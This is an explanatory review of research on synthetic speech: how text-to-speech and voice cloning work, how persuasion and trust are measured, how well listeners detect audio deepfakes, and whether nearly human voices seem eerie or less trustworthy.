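# Whether synthetic voices persuade and earn trust differently from human speakers

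## How synthetic speech is made and how its influence is measured

A synthetic voice is computer-generated speech, whether or not it imitates a particular person. These voices read screens aloud to blind users, narrate videos, answer customer-service lines and, more recently, hold open-ended conversations. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice chat and dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Psychologists, communication researchers and speech engineers have long asked whether listeners trust and follow synthetic voices as they would a human speaker.

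A listener's response to a spoken message can depend on how the voice sounds, where the listener believes it comes from, and what the words say. If a robotic voice fails to persuade people, the cause may be the robotic sound, a distrust of machines, or a weak argument. Much of the research varies two of these factors at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### From rules to conversation

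Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written words into speech. DECtalk, which the computer maker Digital sold from the 1980s, generated speech from rules rather than from recordings of a person. In a human speaker, the vocal cords release pulses of air, and the throat, tongue and lips filter them so that energy travels best at certain frequencies, called formants. Vowels differ from one another mainly in their first two formants. *DECtalk Software* (Hallahan, 1995) describes how the program imitated this process. It converted typed text into phonemes, the smallest sounds that distinguish one word from another. Further rules adjusted each sound to its neighbours and set how the pitch rose and fell over each clause. A digital model of the vocal tract then calculated the sound wave, at 11,025 values per second of speech.

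DECtalk handled prosody, the pitch, rhythm, loudness and pace of speech, poorly. Given the sentence "Tim is leaving?", it raised the pitch at the end but stressed neither "Tim" nor "leaving", because choosing between them requires understanding what the speaker means. Hallahan defended the compromise, saying that neutral intonation "sometimes sounds boring, but at least it does not sound foolish." Listeners could understand DECtalk well enough, but hardly anyone would have mistaken it for a person. A 1999 persuasion experiment used DECtalk as its synthetic speaker.

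Concatenative text-to-speech software searches a voice actor's recordings for pieces that match the input text, from syllables to whole sentences, and joins them. Tan, Qin and colleagues (2021) write in *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* that this method produces clear speech with a timbre close to the actor's, but with uneven stress and emotion. Hallahan had explained the unevenness in the compact version popular in 1995, which stored about 1,500 recorded sound-to-sound transitions for American English. Software could not accurately change the pitch of a stored piece, so the pitch wandered within a single word unless the software was reproducing a phrase from which the pieces had been taken. Hallahan called demonstrations that used such phrases "a devious marketing ploy". A later statistical method predicted pitch, duration and frequency content from text and needed fewer recordings,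 but its voices sounded muffled or buzzing, and still robotic.

Neural TTS, now in general use, relies mostly on trained neural networks. Software first spells out the text as a person would read it, so that "1989" becomes "nineteen eighty nine". A network then predicts a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the speech should have at each frequency from moment to moment, and a second network turns the map into a sound wave. Some systems go from text to sound in one step. Prosody improves because the network learns patterns from recorded speech, such as where the stress in "Tim is leaving?" should fall, without anyone writing rules for them. Tan and colleagues judge the speech clearer and more natural than that of earlier methods.

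A voice clone also needs a recording of the person it imitates. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used a cheap commercial tool to clone 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each. Many current systems are "zero-shot", meaning they copy a new speaker without further training on that speaker's voice. Developers test them by supplying a reference recording and a sentence to speak, then scoring the output for correct words and likeness to the original voice. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) reports a word error rate of 1.49 percent on English sentences. Supplying a transcript of the reference recording brought the clone slightly closer to the original voice but led to a few more wrong words.

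The newest systems do more than read text aloud. In the original ChatGPT voice chat, one model transcribed the user's speech, a second wrote a reply, and a third converted the reply to speech. Replies were slow, and information could be lost between models. Its successor handled audio within a single model but waited for silence before answering, so it could interrupt users who had paused to think. A full-duplex voice model listens and speaks at the same time; DeepLearning.AI's *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026) traces the term to telecom engineering. OpenAI released one such model, GPT-Live, in July 2026 after testing it for safety risks including emotional reliance. Many times a second, it decides whether to talk, wait or interrupt, and it can murmur "mhmm" while the user is speaking.

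OpenAI's model documentation, *GPT-Live 1*, lists audio and text as both inputs and outputs. The model sends hard questions to a separate model and speaks the answer when it arrives, so the voice and the reasoning may come from different systems. Since September 2026, developers have been able to use it on ordinary phone calls, at five cents a minute for the voice layer, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). OpenAI reports that people strongly preferred it to its predecessor in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. Those comparisons concerned pleasantness and flow relative to the older model, so they don't show how it would compare with a human caller.

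### Why an old null result does not carry over

If an experiment found no difference in persuasion between DECtalk's robotic voice and a human speaker, that would be weak evidence that today's more natural voices also match human speakers. DECtalk sounds flat, and listeners know at once that a machine is talking. The flat sound might make the message less persuasive while a machine's reputation for impartiality makes it more persuasive, so that the two effects cancel out. Neural TTS removes the flatness. A good clone may also keep listeners from knowing that a machine is talking, and it may resemble somebody they trust. Each of these changes could make the synthetic voice more or less persuasive than the human one.

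Publication delay makes the problem worse, so the date of a study's recordings matters more than its publication date. Kühne, Fischer and Zhou tested the voices in *The Human Takes It All* (2020) between September 2018 and February 2019. Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri generated the voices in *Attractive synthetic voices* (2025) in December 2022, almost three years before publication.

A finding about "AI voices" is about particular voices from particular software, and knowing a study's date isn't enough to judge how lifelike its voices were. In October 2024 Lavan and colleagues tested two products from one company, ElevenLabs. Listeners took its generic voices for human 41 percent of the time and its clones 58 percent of the time. Differences between companies can be even larger. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), six systems cloned the same set of voices, and their average ratings for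 resemblance to the original speaker ranged from about 40 to about 75. The system rated lowest on that set averaged 59 with a different group of speakers.

### What researchers measure

Credibility is a listener's judgement that a speaker is competent and honest, or that a message is believable. Researchers usually measure it by asking listeners. Kühne and colleagues played clips of two synthetic voices and one human voice to 95 adults, who answered questions such as "How credible did you find the character?" and "Did the voice appear to be trustworthy?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Listeners have nothing at stake in either answer, and they could reasonably answer the two questions differently because the first is about a speaker and the second is about a sound.

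Investment games measure trust by how much money a player will risk. The player gives part of a sum to a partner, the experimenter multiplies the gift, and the partner chooses how much to return. Players who expect to lose out keep their money. Kühne and colleagues describe one such game in which the partner was a robot. Players trusted the robot more with a synthetic voice when it behaved generously, and more with a human voice when it behaved meanly. The amount given measures trust in the partner as a whole, including its conduct as well as its voice.

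Recall is how much of a message a listener can reproduce or recognise afterwards. Researchers commonly score it by counting correct answers to questions about the message's content. A person may remember every claim in an appeal without believing any of them.

The persuasion effect is the change in opinion or action that a message causes, measured against a comparison group. If support for a policy rises by 8 points among people who hear a synthetic voice argue for it, and by 2 points among people who hear nothing, the effect is 6 points. To tell whether a person would have done better or worse, the study also needs a human baseline, a group that hears or talks to a real person. If the human speaker's effect is 7 points, the two effects differ by only 1 point, and a study large enough to detect a 6-point effect may be far too small to detect that difference.

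### Effect sizes, and what a null result leaves open

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their differences into a common unit, the standardised effect size d:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers scatter around their average. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If listeners rate a human speaker's credibility at 5.0 on average and a synthetic speaker's at 4.3, with a standard deviation of 1.4, then d is 0.7 ÷ 1.4, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the two sets of ratings overlap a great deal. If they follow a bell curve, about 31 percent of the human speaker's ratings would fall below the synthetic speaker's average.

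The power of a study is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. A study needs about 64 people in each of two groups to detect d = 0.5 with 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent threshold. The number needed per group is roughly 16 ÷ d², so detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 400. A study with 64 per group would detect an effect of 0.2 only about one time in five.

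Studies in which every participant hears every voice need fewer people, because each listener serves as their own comparison, but they still need enough voices. Bruder and colleagues used four human and four synthetic voices, and Lavan and colleagues used 40 of each. Kühne and colleagues used only one human speaker, so a preference for her recordings may not reflect a preference for human voices in general.

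Failing to find a difference between two voices does not show that they are equal. If two groups of 64 produce exactly the same average, the 95 percent confidence interval for d still runs from about −0.35 to 0.35, wide enough to hide an effect that would matter to a political campaign or a fraudster. In Lavan and colleagues' data, only a small difference in scores separated a nonsignificant result from a significant one. The researchers measured how well listeners told clones from human voices using an index called d′ (a different quantity from d), where zero means no ability. Fifty listeners averaged 0.10, which was not significantly different from zero (p = .10), and they concluded that listeners had no sensitivity to the difference. Six days later, another fifty averaged 0.13, which was significant (p = .018), although both groups were close to guessing.

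To show equality, researchers need a different test, in which they name in advance the smallest difference that would matter and then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 0.2 and 80 percent power, this takes roughly 430 people per group, even when the true difference is zero. Developers have been less strict. Bruder and colleagues note that the makers of NaturalSpeech reported human-like quality because its average listener scores did not differ significantly from those for recordings of people. Their own objection is that averages hide disagreement, since a voice that half the audience loves and half dislikes can match a human speaker's average.

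### Separating the voice from the belief

The cleanest way to separate the effects of a voice's sound and listeners' beliefs about the speaker is to vary them independently. In a hypothetical experiment, half the listeners hear a human read a script, and half hear a synthetic voice read the same script. Within each half, the experimenter tells some listeners that the speaker is human and the others that it is an AI. The invented figures below are persuasion effects, in points on a 100-point opinion scale.

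| Actual voice | Told the speaker is human | Told the speaker is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 6 |
| Synthetic | 9 | 5 |

Within either column, changing the voice from human to synthetic lowers the score by 1 point, which is the effect of sound. Within either row, changing the label from human to AI lowers it by 4 points, which is the effect of belief. A study that tested only the human voice introduced as human and the synthetic voice introduced as AI would get scores of 10 and 5. Four of the five lost points would come from the label, so a better synthesiser could recover only one, but the result would naturally be reported as showing that synthetic voices are half as persuasive.

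The mistake can also hide real effects. If the synthetic sound lowered scores by 4 points and the AI label raised them by 4, the two accurately labeled conditions would have the same score, and the researcher would report no effect.

Gessinger and colleagues used the two-cell comparison in a study summarised by Bruder and colleagues. Participants knew whether each voice was human or Amazon's Alexa, and they rated Alexa as less warm and less comforting. Their ratings could reflect how Alexa sounded, the knowledge that it was Alexa, or both.

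Leaving out the label does not separate the effect of a voice's sound from the effect of what listeners believe about the speaker. Bruder and colleagues asked listeners how much they would like to interact with "this person" and mentioned computers only afterwards, but listeners form their own beliefs from what they hear. Nearly all of them will conclude that DECtalk is a machine, while more than half the judgements of clones as good as Lavan and colleagues' will be "human". The mix of sound and belief in an unlabelled comparison therefore varies with the quality of the voice, so a careful experimenter asks participants at the end what they thought they had heard.

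Testing both human and synthetic voices under both labels requires lying to participants in two of the four conditions. The label may also matter more for one voice than for the other, which statisticians call an interaction, and detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Live conversation is even harder to study, because a full-duplex model and a human caller will not say the same words, so the wording can no longer be held constant.

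Three ideas lead to different predictions for such a table. The theory that Computers Are Social Actors, which Lavan and colleagues invoke, holds that people unthinkingly treat computers as people, so the four cells should differ little. The second idea is that people hold stereotypes about machines, perhaps that they are accurate but cold, so the columns should differ in a direction that depends on the subject. The third is that people believe less of what they hear when the speech is hard to process, so the rows should differ, most for a voice like DECtalk's and hardly at all for a good clone.

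## Whether listeners can tell a synthetic voice from a human one

Listeners who mistake a synthetic voice for a person won't apply their beliefs about machines to it, good or bad. How often they make this mistake depends on the voice, and even more on whether they have been asked to check. People who know that some clips are fake usually judge 60 to 70 percent of them correctly. In one experiment that used a cover story to hide its purpose, almost nobody noticed a fake, though most participants could pick it out once they knew about it.

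### The largest listening test

In the largest test so far, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people through a public online game. In each round, players heard one English clip, answered "real" or "fake", and then saw the right answer. The fakes came from 138 systems, some using text-to-speech and others voice conversion, which makes a recording of one speaker sound like another. Müller also works for Resemble AI, whose voices were among those tested.

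Players recognised 71.2 percent of the fakes and 64.1 percent of the real recordings. Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021) ran an earlier version of the game, with 472 players and 13 older systems, in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*. Müller and Choong report that players of that version recognised 72.9 percent of the fakes and 72.7 percent of the real recordings. Accuracy on fakes therefore fell by only 1.7 points between the two versions, while accuracy on real speech fell by 8.6 points.

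How often players caught fakes varied widely by type of system. They caught 61.3 percent of clips from commercial services, 65.9 percent from systems that generate audio piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates text, and 75.4 percent from an older neural design. The game also played clips more often from systems that had fooled more players, so the 71.2 percent average for fakes is not the rate at which people would catch a typical synthetic voice.

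### Separating hearing from suspicion

Measuring how well people hear the difference requires their accuracy on both real and fake clips, because a listener who answered "fake" every time would catch every fake but get every real clip wrong. Signal detection theory separates the ability to hear a difference from the tendency to give one answer. In this model, every clip leaves some impression of artificiality, fakes leave a stronger one on average, and listeners answer "fake" when the impression passes their threshold.

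Sensitivity, the same d′ that Lavan and colleagues used, is the distance between the average fake and the average real clip, in standard deviations. Bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages, and a negative value means that players leaned towards "fake". Both are calculated from the hit rate H, which is the share of fakes that players called fake, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of real clips that they called fake. For 2026, F is 100 − 64.1, or 35.9 percent. The function z converts each rate to a position on a bell curve, with 50 percent at 0 and 84 percent at about 1.

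d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| False-alarm rate F | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| z(H) | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| z(F) | −0.60 | −0.36 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Bias c | 0.00 | −0.10 |

For 2026, d′ is 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92, and c is −½ × (0.56 − 0.36) = −0.10. An unbiased listener would be right about 73 percent of the time at the 2021 sensitivity and 68 percent at the 2026 sensitivity. These values describe the pooled judgements, and individual players differ in both hearing and bias.

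### Whether listeners have become more sceptical

Müller and Choong call the change a "skepticism shift". They think players hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as they did in 2021 but now distrust authentic recordings.

Lower sensitivity explains roughly 5 of the 8.6 points lost on real speech, and players' lean towards answering "fake" explains the rest. If d′ had dropped from 1.21 to 0.92 with no change in bias, accuracy on both real and fake speech would have been about 68 percent. If d′ had stayed at 1.21, a lean strong enough to cut accuracy on real speech to 64.1 percent would have raised accuracy on fakes to about 80 percent, but accuracy on fakes fell slightly.

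That lean towards "fake" may come from the game itself. Half the clips should have been real, which would put overall accuracy at about 67.7 percent, midway between 71.2 percent for fakes and 64.1 percent for real clips. Müller and Choong report 68.7 percent, which would require roughly 65 percent of the judgements to concern fakes. In their released data, *human perception audio deepfake 2026* (2026), 75 of the first 100 judgements concern fakes. Players saw the answer after every round, so they could learn that "fake" was the better guess. However, a player who knew the true mix and wanted the highest score would have guessed "fake" much more often than these players did. The 2021 mix can't be calculated this way because accuracy on real and fake clips was almost identical.

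The real recordings also changed, from a single research collection in 2021, ASVspoof 2019, to three other sources in 2026. One of these, LJSpeech, consists of one woman's recordings, and the system names in the released data show that developers had trained many of the fake voices on them. Players who had just heard several fakes of her voice had good reason to doubt her real recordings.

The 2021 players also had more practice, averaging about 32 rounds each, compared with 20 in 2026. Beginners in both studies were right about 67 percent of the time. With practice, the 2021 players reached 80 percent and the 2026 players reached 71 percent. Müller and colleagues originally gave 80 percent as the human score, and the later paper does not explain why it gives 72.8 percent for the same study. If the higher figure is the right baseline, sensitivity has fallen further than the 72.8 percent figure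 implies.

An online quiz suggests that synthetic voices have changed more than listeners' ability to detect them. Lancaster University's *Speech editions* (2026) describes the quiz, which draws short clips from ASVspoof 2019, the collection used in the 2021 game. By July 2026, its 1,681 responses averaged 69.8 percent correct, so recent listeners do nearly as well on the old clips as the 2021 players did. Lancaster publishes only a combined score for real and fake clips, so the results don't show whether people now doubt recordings that they would have believed in 2021.

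Doubt about genuine recordings would do harm even where no fake exists. Müller and Choong point to journalism, court cases and personal communication, which all rely on people believing real recordings. Someone caught on tape could also more easily dismiss the tape as AI. But the evidence that people generally doubt real recordings is weak, because listeners in other tests have tended to judge voices as real. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played 300 people equal numbers of real and cloned voices. The listeners correctly identified 67.4 percent of the real voices and 60.8 percent of the clones, and they answered "real" slightly more than half the time.

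### Clones, generic voices and hyperrealism

Better fakes can make people doubt real voices even when public attitudes haven't changed. On a single day in October 2024, Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings to two groups. One group heard them mixed with generic AI voices, which copy no particular person, and judged the human recordings to be human 81 percent of the time. The other group heard them mixed with voice clones and did so 62 percent of the time. Lavan and colleagues suggest that convincing clones led listeners to second-guess themselves. The 19-point gap is more than twice the fall that Müller and Choong found between 2021 and 2026.

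The team looked for "hyperrealism", an effect found in face research, in which people judge AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. They found no such effect for voices overall. Listeners rated how real each voice sounded on a scale from 0 to 100. Generic voices averaged 44.7 and human voices 64.0. Clones averaged 56.6, compared with 57.6 for the human voices heard alongside them.

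A third group heard generic, cloned and human voices together, and judged 39 percent of the generic voices, 70 percent of the clones and 72 percent of the human voices to be human. The reported d′ of 2.93 for generic voices in this group doesn't fit these percentages, which imply about 0.9. Some clones sounded more real than the people they copied, but each clone spoke only one sentence, so the choice of sentence may explain the difference. This effect, called hyperrealism, may also depend on the setting. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a study of AI-generated mindfulness exercises, describes it for unlabelled AI voices, and the researchers suggest that a calm synthetic voice suits the exercise.

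Lavan and colleagues had the first two groups rate how dominant and how trustworthy each voice sounded before revealing that any were AI-generated. Both kinds of synthetic voice sounded more dominant than human voices. Generic voices scored 58.1 against 40.4, and clones 49.4 against 44.0. Generic voices also sounded slightly more trustworthy (57.9 against 53.8), but the clones' lead in trustworthiness (58.9 against 57.1) was not statistically significant. Earlier studies had mostly found synthetic voices less trustworthy. These ratings come from unsuspecting listeners who heard a sentence about rainbows, with no request or claim to judge.

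The title of the university's announcement, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, is nearly true of the clones in this experiment, but listeners could still tell the generic voices from human ones fairly often.

### Marking the synthetic parts, and overconfidence

In most tests, listeners judge each clip as a whole. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) instead asked 47 native English speakers to mark the places where a clip sounded artificial. Five clips were authentic, five were fully synthetic, and ten were human recordings with synthetic passages spliced in. The researchers divided each clip into 0.2-second windows and counted unmarked windows as judged authentic. By this measure, participants were 96.4 percent accurate on the authentic clips and only 8.3 percent accurate on the fully synthetic ones. In the spliced clips, they marked 29.3 percent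 of the synthetic windows and 11.4 percent of the real ones.

The 8.3 percent figure overstates how badly participants did. Someone who flags only two odd words in a long, fully synthetic clip gets nearly the whole clip wrong, despite having noticed a problem. When Erscoi and Kinnunen combined everyone's marks into one verdict per clip, all five fully synthetic clips were classified as partly synthetic. The group underestimated how much of each clip was synthetic but didn't mistake any of them for an authentic recording. Participants also rated the fully synthetic clips much lower for sound quality than the authentic ones, with a standardised difference of about 1.5.

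Participants were also overconfident. Their confidence averaged 71.5 percent, while their combined verdicts were right for 12 of the 20 clips, or 60 percent. The size of this gap is uncertain because it compares individual confidence with group accuracy on very few clips. The researchers attached a "verified source" label to clips at random, and it had no reliable effect on accuracy.

Misplaced confidence can come from treating hesitations as signs of a human speaker. In a small experiment reported in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 listeners clips of two men and two AI voices delivering the same scam-call scripts. Listeners most often answered "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. They took "um", pauses and stumbles as signs of a person, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into both versions.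 For several misjudged clips, about half the listeners were "very confident". Bhatti and colleagues call the overall accuracy of 37.5 percent worse than chance, but they counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. Their sensitivity estimate, a d′ of about zero, suggests that listeners were guessing.

### Why the results differ

How often a synthetic voice passes for human depends heavily on the software. *The State Of TTS* (Srinivasa Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) measured how often listeners took a voice for human, using conversational recordings by professional actors as the comparison. Listeners took two commercial products for human 71.5 and 69.9 percent of the time, about as often as the actors (70.7 percent). The rates for five systems that anyone can download ranged from 30.5 to 50.3 percent. One of these, XTTS, had received higher quality ratings than the actors but passed for human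 only 41.8 percent of the time, so a high quality rating is poor evidence that listeners will take a voice for human.

Barrington and colleagues and Lavan and colleagues both used ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool, but the accuracy figures from the first study imply a d′ of about 0.7, compared with 0.1 in the second. Differences in how the clips were prepared may explain much of this gap. Lavan and colleagues used only read sentences and removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the human and synthetic clips. Barrington and colleagues included spontaneous answers and kept the recordings closer to their original state. Every listener in their study correctly classified the same six clips, all of which were real and five of which were unscripted. These clips contained mouth clicks, background noise and "ums". Removing such details allows a cleaner comparison of voices, but it also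 removes evidence that listeners might use.

In Barrington and colleagues' main test, listeners were better at detecting synthetic voices in longer clips and in unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 56.7 percent for scripted clips, 76.7 percent for unscripted ones, and 83.3 percent for clips that combined the two. The unscripted clips tended to be longer, and the follow-up was too small to separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. The researchers suggest that people who doubt a caller should ask open-ended questions.

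Studies disagree on whether language affects how well listeners spot fakes. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, tested 529 people, who spotted fakes 73 percent of the time in both English and Mandarin. San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, tested 54 native speakers of Spanish or Japanese, who averaged 59 percent accuracy and did better in their own language. Native English speakers had an advantage in the 2021 game but no significant one in 2026. These results don't show that one language is harder to imitate than another, because the fakes differ from study to study.

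A live conversation gives listeners more chances to notice that a voice is synthetic. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded volunteers talking to nine voice systems, including GPT-4o, and asked other people whether the second speaker was human. Depending on the system, they answered "human" 7 to 31 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for conversations between two people in English and 70 percent in Chinese. The systems came close to people in logic and memory, but listeners could recognize them by their regular rhythm, lack of hesitation and weak emotional expression. The researchers finished collecting these judgements in September 2025, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-Live, so listeners may mistake newer systems for people more often.

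Unlike most scam targets, all these listeners knew they were looking for fakes. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*, told 31 people in the Czech Republic that the study was testing voice messaging. The participants played a game over WhatsApp in which a narrator sent five voice messages, each making three claims about a country, and they had to pick out the false claim. One message used a fake of the narrator's voice. The researchers had asked participants to report anything unusual, but they gave the detection rate as 3.2 percent, or one person in 31.

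Most participants could hear the difference when they listened for it. *Assessing the Human Ability to Recognize Synthetic Speech in Ordinary Conversation* (Prudký, Firc and Malinka, 2023), the first report of the experiment, says that 83.9 percent identified the fake message after learning that there was one, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing among five messages. The sample was small and the study used a single voice. Twelve specialists had rated the fake only "fair", at 3 out of 5, so a better clone would presumably have been even harder to notice.

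## How trustworthy unfamiliar synthetic voices sound

Listeners start to judge a stranger's trustworthiness within a second of hearing the voice, and they judge synthetic voices too. In most experiments with voices made before 2023, listeners found synthetic speakers less trustworthy or less appealing than human ones. That gap had closed for some voices by October 2024, when Lavan and colleagues ran their tests. There is only weak evidence for the popular theory that people distrust nearly human voices more than plainly robotic ones. It is unclear whether a trustworthy-sounding voice makes people act more trustingly.

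### Which vocal cues suggest trustworthiness

A voice's pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, typically 100 to 120 times a second in men and 200 to 240 in women. Intonation is how pitch rises and falls over a phrase. English speakers usually produce four to six syllables a second. Voice quality includes roughness and breathiness. Researchers often measure it with the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which compares regular vibration in a voice with irregular noise, so a hoarse voice scores low.

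Two theories describe how listeners infer character from these cues, though the inferences may be wrong. According to the "frequency code", a low pitch suggests a large body and therefore dominance, while a high pitch suggests a small, unthreatening speaker. According to the "effort code", fast speech suggests knowledge and commitment.

*How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025) reviews 24 experiments. It records the direction of each result but does not calculate average effect sizes. The counts below come from its summary and exclude two experiments that analysed the listeners' own voices as they talked to a machine.

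| Cue | Effect on perceived trustworthiness |
|---|---|
| Faster pace | Higher in 5 of 7 studies |
| Rising or varied intonation | Higher in 4 of 5 |
| Longer excerpt | Higher in 2 of 2 |
| More loudness, or more varied loudness | Higher in 2 of 4 |
| Higher pitch (human speakers only) | Higher in 2 of 11, lower in 4, no reliable effect in 4, dependent on context in 1 |
| Higher harmonics-to-noise ratio | Higher in 1 of 4, lower in 2, no reliable effect in 1 |

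Pace and intonation have the most consistent support. In one Japanese experiment, 466 people watched videos of the same woman speaking at 330 or 510 syllables a minute, and they trusted her more at the faster speed. In two of the other studies that favoured fast speech, the researchers also raised the pitch, so pace may not explain the whole effect. In the one study that leaned the other way, listeners tended to prefer a slower, lower and quieter voice for an animated mental-wellness adviser, though the difference was not significant. Listeners also consistently trusted a speaker more after two or three seconds of speech than after a single word or vowel, but this result reveals little about voices.

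The findings on pitch conflict even when researchers use the same recordings. When one team asked listeners to rate 64 Scottish speakers saying "hello", they rated the men with higher voices as more trustworthy. Another team took 33 of those recordings, made a higher and a lower version of each, and asked which sounded more trustworthy. Listeners chose the lower one. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues suggest that rating a voice and choosing between two voices may produce different answers. Men with naturally high voices may also have other qualities that listeners like, whereas the second team changed only the pitch.

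How people judge a voice also depends on the context and the listener. Listeners tended to prefer lower voices in political speech. In another experiment, women trusted low-pitched men more when the words were friendly or helpful, and high-pitched men more when the words were antisocial. In the Scottish recordings, native English speakers preferred a lower harmonics-to-noise ratio, while Spanish listeners preferred a higher one. People may also favour voices that resemble their own, as Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025) found in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*.

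It is hard to tell from these results how to make a synthetic voice sound trustworthy. Ten of the 24 studies concerned talking machines, and half of those linked higher pitch or a wider pitch range in the machine's voice to more trust. But three of those five used recordings of people as the machine's voice. A fourth raised pitch, pace and loudness together, and the fifth varied pitch range. The two studies that changed only the average pitch of synthetic voices found no significant effect on trust. The machine studies also used few voices, typically two. In a pilot test reported in *I Know You're Listening* (2025), listeners found a synthetic voice more comforting and appropriate when its pitch suited the setting, such as a café or a nightclub, but they still preferred a human voice.

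Only six of the 24 studies clearly defined trust. A listener who calls a voice trustworthy might mean that the speaker sounds honest, competent or pleasant. That ambiguity also affects comparisons between human and synthetic voices.

### Whether nearly human voices are eerie

The theory that people dislike nearly human voices comes from robotics. In his "uncanny valley" hypothesis, Masahiro Mori proposed that robots become more appealing as they become more lifelike, but that an almost human robot makes people uneasy until the imitation is close to perfect. If voices follow the same pattern, a good but imperfect neural TTS voice should make people more uneasy than DECtalk does.

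Kühne and colleagues expected to find this pattern when they tested two synthetic voices in 2018 and 2019, IBM's Watson and the voice of Sophia, a humanoid robot. Listeners heard these voices and a woman's speak lines from Sophia's interviews. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the woman's voice 5.82 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.30 for Watson's and 3.26 for Sophia's. They also liked the woman's voice far more, rating it 5.58, compared with 3.16 for Watson's and 3.02 for Sophia's. They found the synthetic voices eerier, rating both almost 3.8, compared with 1.89 for the woman's.

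Listeners who rated a synthetic voice as more humanlike also rated its speaker as less eerie, by about 0.65 points for each extra point of human-likeness. The researchers had predicted the opposite, but this result compares listeners who heard the same voice, while an uncanny valley is a difference between voices. Neither synthetic voice was close to human anyway, with average human-likeness scores of 3.00 and 2.72, compared with 6.51 for the woman.

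One listener commented, "It is like my toaster is speaking to me." Several seemed bothered by a clash between words and tone, as when a flat voice said it loved British architecture. Listeners praised the woman's breathing and the small sounds of her mouth opening, which helped them imagine a person. Most of the listeners were not native English speakers, and they were more lenient, rating Watson's voice 3.51 for trustworthiness while native speakers rated it 2.57. A mostly native audience would probably have produced an even larger gap between human and synthetic voices.

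Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022) ran a better test, with a wider range of voices, in *Robot Voices in Daily Life*. They played one of five German voices to each of 163 people in Austria. They introduced every voice as that of a new service robot, although one was a recording of a professional speaker with the breaths removed. Each voice spoke for a little over two minutes about the history and workings of robots, and listeners rated it on scales from 1 to 5. Since all the listeners were told the same thing about the source, differences in their ratings should mostly reflect the sound.

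| Voice | Human-likeness | Eeriness | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, breaths removed | 3.85 | 2.14 | 4.06 |
| Amazon's "Vicki" | 2.19 | 2.41 | 3.15 |
| Microsoft's older "Hedda" | 1.99 | 2.82 | 2.64 |
| "Vicki" with cartoonishly high pitch | 1.65 | 3.32 | 1.90 |
| "Vicki" with metallic echo | 1.52 | 3.45 | 2.16 |

Eeriness fell steadily as human-likeness rose. The human recording was the least eerie, though it should have been the eeriest if people dislike a mismatch between a lifelike voice and being told that a robot is speaking. Schreibelmayr and Mara had removed the breaths from this recording so that it would sound highly realistic but not perfectly natural, which makes it the experiment's closest example of a nearly human voice.

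The study's design limits what it can show about an uncanny valley. The two least humanlike voices were distorted versions of a better one, so people may have disliked the distortion rather than the robotic quality. No voice scored between 2.19 and 3.85 for human-likeness, and a dip could lie in that range. With 34 listeners in each group, the difference in eeriness between "Vicki" and the human recording was also small enough to be chance.

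Participants also rated how acceptable they would find the robot in various jobs. Averaged over all five voices, acceptance was 4.07 for information and navigation and 3.46 for business and finance, but only 1.98 for care and 1.68 for companionship. Acceptance was higher for more humanlike voices in every job, and this link was slightly stronger for care than for navigation. Still, even the best voice did not make people keen on a robot carer. Participants were rating imagined uses, and the researchers did not ask whether the voice sounded trustworthy.

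*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review of eeriness and trust, covers another experiment that compared human and synthetic voices on a small humanoid robot. The experiment had only eight participants, too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Whether neural voices inspire less trust than older ones

The main evidence for an uncanny valley in trust comes from *A New Uncanny Valley?* (Do, McMahan and Wisniewski, 2022). The researchers recruited 79 people, mostly through American university mailing lists. Each participant watched an animated woman argue for about two minutes that universities should require a comprehensive final-year exam. She spoke with one of three voices: Amazon's standard concatenative voice, Joanna; the neural version of Joanna; or a recording of a human woman. The researchers expected the neural voice to make a better impression than the standard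 one because listeners in an earlier study had found it more natural and humanlike.

It did not. The trustworthiness score combined ratings of how trustworthy, sincere, honest and active the speaker seemed.

| Voice | Trustworthiness (average) | Increase in support for the exams |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.47 | 1.88 |
| Standard TTS | 3.95 | 1.96 |
| Neural TTS | 3.56 | 2.00 |

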